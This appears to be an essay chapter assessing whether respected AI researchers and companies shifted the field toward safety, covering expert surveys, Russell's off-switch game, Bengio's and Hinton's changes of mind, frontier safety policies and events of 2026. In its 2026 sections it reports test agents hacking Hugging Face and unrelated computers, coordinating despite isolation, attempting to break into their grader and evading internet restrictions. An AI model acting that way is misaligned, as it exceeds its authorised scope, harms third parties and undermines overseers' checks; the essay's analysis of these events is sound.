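In December 2024, Grace's team asked researchers when machines could do every occupation. Their answer was 2098, 56 years later than their answer to a question that sounds nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. The change in forecasts between surveys is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the question stayed the same.

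Surveys more than a year apart can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. GPT-4 and the warnings arrived within weeks of each other, and the next survey came five months later. Separating the effects would have required surveying one random sample of researchers in February 2023 and another in June, or asking the same people which events had affected them. Even surveys in February and June would have had trouble separating the effect of the warnings from that of GPT-4, which came out in March.

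### Who answers and who doesn't

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in December 2024 didn't reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

Paul Christiano estimated how large this effect might be in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something like extinction. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be only 18%. For example, if 180 of 1,000 researchers were worried, and 30% of them replied compared with 10% of the others, 54 of the 136 replies, or 40%, would come from worried researchers. Christiano thought a threefold difference implausibly large, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. If the worried were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be 25%.

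When people know the subject in advance, those who choose to take part can be very unrepresentative. Before a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. AI Impacts avoids this problem by describing its subject as "the future of AI progress" and paying people to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction.

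Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to have filled in a survey because of it, so an excess of enthusiasts among the respondents doesn't explain the headline figure. But this also makes the figure weaker as a forecast, because an estimate from someone who has barely considered the question shows little more than that she doesn't dismiss it.

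The response rate has fallen with every survey, from 21% to 10%, which makes small changes between years harder to trust. Even 10% isn't unusually low, though, since a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got replies from 4%. One commenter on the 2023 results suggested inviting 4,000 people at random and offering each $100, about twice what AI Impacts paid. A smaller survey that most people answered would probably be more useful than a larger one with a low response rate.

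Paying respondents more wouldn't solve the problem of whom to invite. Portfolio reports that Grace's team thinks researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented, since their companies publish less and less at the conferences where the team finds its respondents. Those are the researchers whose habits matter most. The surveys also weight everyone equally, so a student with one paper counts as much as Yoshua Bengio. That is right for measuring opinion in the field, but it means the results can't show whether eminent researchers changed their minds first and others followed.

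### Familiarity and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the reasons behind these opinions. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety. Many of those working on safety were recruited through the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the study.

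He asked how well they knew several terms. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. "Instrumental convergence" is the argument that an AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself. Muehlhauser and Bostrom had used this argument in 2014. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

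| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better. He calls the gap in knowledge striking, though it is less so beside his own figures for ordinary machine learning, where 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how programs learn. Researchers specialise, and many don't know the vocabulary of neighbouring specialities. They can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives to preserve themselves, more than twice the share who knew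 the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well.

People who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, advocates could win people over by explaining their views.

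His data don't establish that familiarity with the subject causes concern. People who are already worried have a reason to read about it and learn its terms, so the concern may come first. The correlations are also small. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Its correlation with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe was close to zero, at 0.09.

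The safety researchers in the sample alone could produce much of this correlation. They scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else, on a five-point scale, for agreement that the risks are overstated. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity has a standard deviation of 1.3. With safety researchers as 9% of the sample, the correlation would be about −0.19 even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's view of the risks. Learning the term is unlikely to be why these researchers chose a career in safety.

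Field also ran a small experiment, which could in principle show cause and effect. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: an excerpt by Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became very slightly more concerned, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts raised concern no more than the WIRED article did. Participants found Russell the most convincing.

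This is one of the few randomised tests of whether an eminent messenger sways AI researchers, and it detected no effect. But only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a shift of half a point. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also not much like working for years alongside someone you admire.

### Wanting more safety research and doing it

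In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These answers don't quite contradict each other, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention, but they do show that saying researchers should be concerned commits a person to little.

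The 2016 AI Impacts survey measured the gap more precisely. After reading Russell's argument, 70% of respondents said that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But only about 8% said that working on it at that time was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and nearly two-thirds said it was less valuable. These answers are consistent, because a researcher can think a problem is important but also premature, or too vague to make progress on, which was the difficulty Russell himself had pointed out in 2014.

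For the same reason, we shouldn't make too much of the contrast between the 70% who wanted more safety research in 2023 and the 1.5% of papers that Silva classed as safety that year. Researchers can want more safety research without planning to do it themselves. If every respondent wanted safety's share to rise from 1.5% to 5%, only about one researcher in 30 would have to change subject. The share had passed 5% by 2025, which may be the increase that many researchers wanted.

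The theory depends on those 29 taking more care in whatever they already do. The large surveys have barely measured this. Their questions are about what society or the field should prioritise. The useful questions would be whether a respondent tested her last model for dangerous behaviour, whether she has ever delayed a paper because of a test result, and what her co-authors would have thought if she had. Gates's follow-up, in which 12 of 82 researchers reported some new action at work, comes closer to measuring such care than any of the large surveys.

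Newer studies have mostly added opinions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), to which Field contributed, reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With about 100 respondents, each of these percentages could be off by nine or ten points through chance alone.

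A few people have publicly explained how their opinions affect what they do. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 by the autumn of 2026. It found the interviewees through its own contacts, so they aren't a representative sample of those companies' staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. He stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would leave if he stopped believing that. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

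## What leading researchers and companies said and did, 2014 to 2026

Stuart Russell comes closest to the famous professor in the theory. TIME reported in a profile that, according to the book's website, 1,547 colleges and universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. In the third edition, from 2009, the two described Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness into an AI from the start. Students could therefore read about Friendly AI in a book their teachers trusted, years before Russell began to campaign. By Silva's count, only 0.5% of the papers at leading conferences in 2020 were about safety, so a textbook passage evidently does little on its own.

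### Russell's reasons and the letter of 2015

Russell's interest grew around 2013. According to TIME, he became preoccupied with the question "What if we succeed?", and an email from Human Rights Watch that year prompted him to campaign against autonomous weapons. When GiveWell interviewed him in February 2014, he said that the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because progress had sped up and a company could earn billions from a small improvement to an algorithm. He also thought his colleagues had misjudged their own interests, because the public would tolerate advanced AI only if it seemed safe, as with nuclear power.

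He drew partly on Friendly AI writers, using an argument from Nick Bostrom's work in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. But the speed of progress and the money behind it made the problem urgent for him in 2014.

Russell then proposed a different way to build AI, which few advocates had done. Designers normally give a machine an objective and let it optimise. According to Gulf News, Russell came to see this as a profoundly dangerous mistake by the entire field. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and have to learn it from them. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* traces the idea to a winter evening in 2014, when he was listening to choral music on the Paris Metro.

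*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues, shows why the uncertainty might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. If it acts, it can expect 2 points. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it lets the owner decide, and she stops it only when the action is bad, it can expect 6 points, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. With U as the action's value to the owner, the general rule is:

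E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

A robot that is unsure whether an action is good can gain by waiting for its owner's decision, provided she judges the action correctly. This partly answers the problem Yudkowsky posed at the end of the 2013 meeting, when he asked for an AI that pursues a goal but doesn't interfere with its off switch. But a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and Yudkowsky objected that a robot will stop deferring once it has learned enough about its owner.

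Russell, the field's best-known textbook author, founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on such ideas, and it has trained a number of safety researchers. Companies haven't adopted his main proposal, though. So far they have mostly used one part of his method, training models on people's preferences, which also made chatbots more pleasant. They usually treat the resulting reward model as the objective, and the trained system has no built-in uncertainty about what its users want.

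Russell's advocacy had more visible results when he acted with others. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on threats to humanity, published an open letter on research priorities. Russell helped write the longer document that accompanied it, which cited MIRI's papers alongside ordinary research on checking and securing software. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed the letter. The signers asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a goal few people oppose, and signing didn't commit them to believing that AI could cause extinction. LeCun later became the most prominent critic of that idea.

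Elon Musk soon gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it made grants to 37 research projects. The grants changed what some researchers worked on. It's less clear that the famous signatures did, except by making the subject respectable enough for researchers to seek grants in it.

### Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

Bengio read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* but was mostly unpersuaded. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says that he understood the argument and became more aware of the danger, but still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He was glad that some people studied safety and went on trying to give neural networks the ability to reason.

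An eminent researcher wrote a careful book, and Bengio, an eminent colleague, read it with an open mind but carried on as before. Better conditions for the theory are hard to imagine. Bengio also wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the subject for about a decade.

ChatGPT had more effect on Bengio. He first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 seemed to reason better still. As far as he could tell, its developers had kept much the same basic design and made it larger. He revised his forecast to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He started to read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. TIME reports that he took all winter and much of the spring of 2023 to adjust.

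He also credits Hinton with the argument that an AI that merely matched human principles of intelligence would soon learn much faster than people can. Two copies of a neural network can share what they have learned by exchanging the numbers inside them, whereas people have to talk, at about 39 bits a second. Reading out a billion 16-bit numbers at that rate would take about 13 years, and large models contain hundreds of billions.

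Hinton had changed his mind that spring for similar reasons, and left Google to speak freely. He too had encountered the Friendly AI arguments long before. Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*, reports that Hinton told Bostrom he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Asked why he did the research if he thought people would misuse it, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

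So the arguments alone didn't change what either man did. Bengio's account names neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom, though it retells Leo Szilard's quarrel with Enrico Fermi over which of them was being conservative. Friendly AI writers may have influenced him through Russell, whose book discusses both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Arguably, they had supplied an explanation of the danger that became convincing once the technology had advanced enough.

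The two cases do count against Planck's view. Hinton was 75 and Bengio 59, and both had built their careers on the methods that now worried them. Bengio writes that it was painful to think his work might have been harmful. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design AI without goals of its own, so his change of belief did change his practice.

### The two letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another letter. Its signers, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, asked every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

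Two months later the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Obsolete reports that Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other top laboratories. *TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, and Russell, calls the statement a significant increase in coordinated concern. It also quotes a joint announcement by Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden a few days after the statement, in which they promised to work together on AI safety and referred to the warning by AI's pioneers.

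Of the two letters, company heads signed the one that asked nothing specific of them. That letter helped get the attention of two governments, which fits Seth Baum's point about choosing messengers people respect. But surveys found no rise in researchers' median estimate of the danger by that October, and nobody stopped training a model because of either letter.

### LeCun, Ng and the case against alarm

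LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and ran AI research at Meta for years. He thinks people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He argues that humans want power because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers have no reason to give machines the same drive. He also considers language models a dead end, because they lack a good understanding of the physical world and can't really plan. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, much as they made jet engines reliable, and he thinks restricting open models would hand control of the technology to a few companies.

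LeCun's first argument doesn't fully answer Muehlhauser and Bostrom's, in which an AI seeks resources whether or not it wants power. He would answer that designers can add objectives that rule out such behaviour, so the dispute returns to how hard those objectives are to specify. The comparison with jet engines works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. His claim about planning has held up less well, since AI agents were carrying out long, coordinated hacking campaigns by 2026, though he could still be right that human-level AI needs a different design.

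Andrew Ng may have reached even more AI researchers than LeCun, because millions of people have taken his online courses. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he said he couldn't see how AI would cause human extinction and that he expected it to help against real threats such as pandemics. He also suspected large companies of stoking fear to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors.

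Ng has been willing to discuss AI risk, however. *TASRA* notes that he and Bengio jointly called for clearer accounts of the concrete risks. A newsletter item from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, repeats the BBC's report that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never said this to anyone.

This disagreement is a serious problem for the theory. A young researcher who wants to follow the field's most respected people can follow Hinton and Bengio or LeCun and Ng, and will probably choose whichever pair makes her own work easier to defend. Bengio suggests that psychological biases, including his own, help explain why such able people disagree. Money could also matter, since LeCun spoke while working for Meta, though Hinton ended up on the other side after a decade at Google.

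### Companies that began with safety in mind

Friendly AI writers had a more direct influence on entrepreneurs than on professors. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly joking at Yudkowsky's expense, adding that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone to speed up advanced AI.

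OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

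Dario Amodei had already left OpenAI by then. He feared that it didn't take AI's downsides seriously enough, according to Lawfare, and in 2021 he co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's description of its strategy as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

Amodei doesn't present himself as a follower of the Friendly AI writers. He says he came to understand the risks after he joined the field in 2014, although he had spent an afternoon arguing about them with Yudkowsky in 2013. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he warns against "doomerism", which he defines as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He says that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied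 in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this account was false and meant to lower the status of people more worried than Amodei. Whoever is right, Amodei, a respected insider, seems to think it helps his case to keep his distance from the people who made it first.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei expects a safety-minded company to change its rivals through what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes three ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract the best staff, so competitors have to match those practices. And Anthropic's published, detailed risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

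His example of the second is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He sees similar effects among customers and the press.

This differs from the theory because rivals need only lose engineers to Anthropic, not admire it. This pressure could therefore work on a company whose managers think the danger is imaginary, as long as enough of the people it wants to hire disagree. But it works only for practices that candidates notice and care about, and it should weaken if engineers become easier to replace.

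The evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he has good reason to remember the successes. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates will praise a practice just to fit in, which could mislead the other company about how much it matters. His bigger objection is that Anthropic gets its rivals to compete on safety by competing with them to build superintelligence, and it spurs them on in both races.

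Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but to check this we would need to know how careful and how fast its rivals would have been without it.

### How safety policies spread, and how Anthropic weakened its own

Frontier safety policies are the best test so far of whether Friendly AI researchers can change the norms of machine learning. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy, based partly on ideas from Beth Barnes's team, that required stronger security and safeguards if tests showed that a model could do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic didn't have those protections in place, it would pause.

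OpenAI published a similar policy that December, Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, and Meta and xAI followed in February 2025. This is the order we would expect if Amodei's account is right. But the British government had also asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its policy a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to have one by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs within days of that deadline. It seems likely that Anthropic provided the template and governments got the slower companies to use it.

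Anthropic at first kept to its policy. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make dangerous weapons, so it applied its stricter safeguards before releasing the model. But Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had rewritten the policy that February and would no longer keep its pledge to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

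The change follows from Anthropic's calculated bet. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one gets ahead, and the world may be no safer. But every company in a close race can reason this way, as in the prisoner's dilemma. No law or customer had required the promise. Rivals who looked to Anthropic for an example learned that even the most safety-minded developer thought keeping the promise alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

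### The summer of 2026

The title of Transformer's report on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, turned out to be premature, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their work within six months.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the summary of the findings in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

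OpenAI wasn't alone. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work soon afterwards. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

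These actions are much stronger evidence of changed conduct than any letter, because the companies gave up time and sales. But they are weak evidence of influence, because both companies were reacting to their own agents breaking into other people's computers.

### Who followed Amodei in September

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

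His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with others, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei also explained why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models had enough of these abilities to be worth studying. His position is consistent, but it implies that researchers who asked for caution in 2023 were wrong to ask then.

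His peers responded within two days. As Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, but only Altman promised to let evaluators in as well. In his reply, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, which suggests that he wasn't simply following. If so, both men had probably drawn similar conclusions from the same events.

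Amodei himself seems to have followed others. He linked to the employees' letter when he wrote about "pacing the frontier". That September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Employees are hard to replace and know what happens inside the company, so they may have more influence on a chief executive than a famous professor does.

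Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed out that Meta delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position has some merit, because a common slowdown isn't needed if each company holds back models that aren't ready. But this relies on every company judging its own models honestly while its rivals release theirs. President Trump and Chinese state media also rejected a slowdown outright, and Chinese state media described it as a way to hold China back.

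### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord created no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

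Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signers did not name a common auditor or a standard testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise with either a thorough audit or a superficial one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg, who had just argued against slowing down, spoke in favour of the accord at the White House. His positions were consistent, because the accord did not require him to slow down.

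The accord spread part of Amodei's first step to companies that hadn't volunteered for it. But any company in their position would have wanted to show that it had auditors. They signed soon after several embarrassing incidents, at the invitation of a president whose officials were considering whether to make the framework binding. The next day, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

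### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic began to keep its September promise within five weeks, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, which makes it harder for Anthropic to use removals to hide bad news.

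Security specialists were divided. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard.

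Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of development. He said that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind.

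UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were moving. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Smaller experiments continued, so the company will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

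A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and letting companies raise the limits as safety methods improve. To measure progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each correct next word a 25% chance scores 4, and one that gives it a 50% chance scores 2. OpenAI promised to publish its scores, although competitors could learn from them.

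OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had presented the idea on 22 November, so the proposal wasn't simply a reply to Anthropic. He has admitted that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei wanted a law with licensed auditors and a regulator able to block dangerous models, because he no longer thought voluntary measures were enough.

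The table separates what people said from what they promised and did, as of early December 2026.

| Who | Statement or promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio and company heads, 2023 | Said that preventing extinction should be a global priority | They had promised no particular action |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Promised 20% of its computing power for safety research | Disbanded the team within a year |
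| Anthropic, 2023 | Promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Applied stricter safeguards in 2025, dropped the pledge in 2026 |
| Musk and Hassabis, September 2026 | Supported pacing | They had promised no particular action |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Promised to admit outside evaluators | METR's team started in October |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Promised to do the same | It had not said that a team had started |
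| Six companies, September 2026 | Promised audits and board oversight | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delayed its next model until January | The delay was still under way |

### Why they slowed down

Critics suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed slowing AI development out of self-interest rather than concern for humanity. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum any company had raised in a listing. The fuller Chinese version of UA.News's article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, sets out the suspicions. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that slowing down suits the leading companies financially, because each new model costs more than the last. Jensen Huang opposes a slowdown, which would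 reduce orders for the chips his company, Nvidia, sells.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although there was good news from a broker and a stock index at the same time. If delays don't hurt the share price, they are less of a sacrifice than Amodei suggests, but they may also be easier for other companies to copy.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators. He argues that companies usually do that slowly and in private, and that they lose influence when an issue becomes politically important, as AI has. Amodei was also worried about AI well before the share sale. He had worked on AI safety since at least 2016, and in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving too slowly.

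Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses, since each pause came soon after one. They are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's November delay, which no law required. Amodei's fear that AI had begun to speed up its own development better explains that decision. This looks like a respected leader setting an expensive example for his own reasons, the kind of example the theory depends on, although he could do it only because he runs the company.

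Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes them as saying that OpenAI's September pause had a "real competitive cost". The companies can't easily solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together, because a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.
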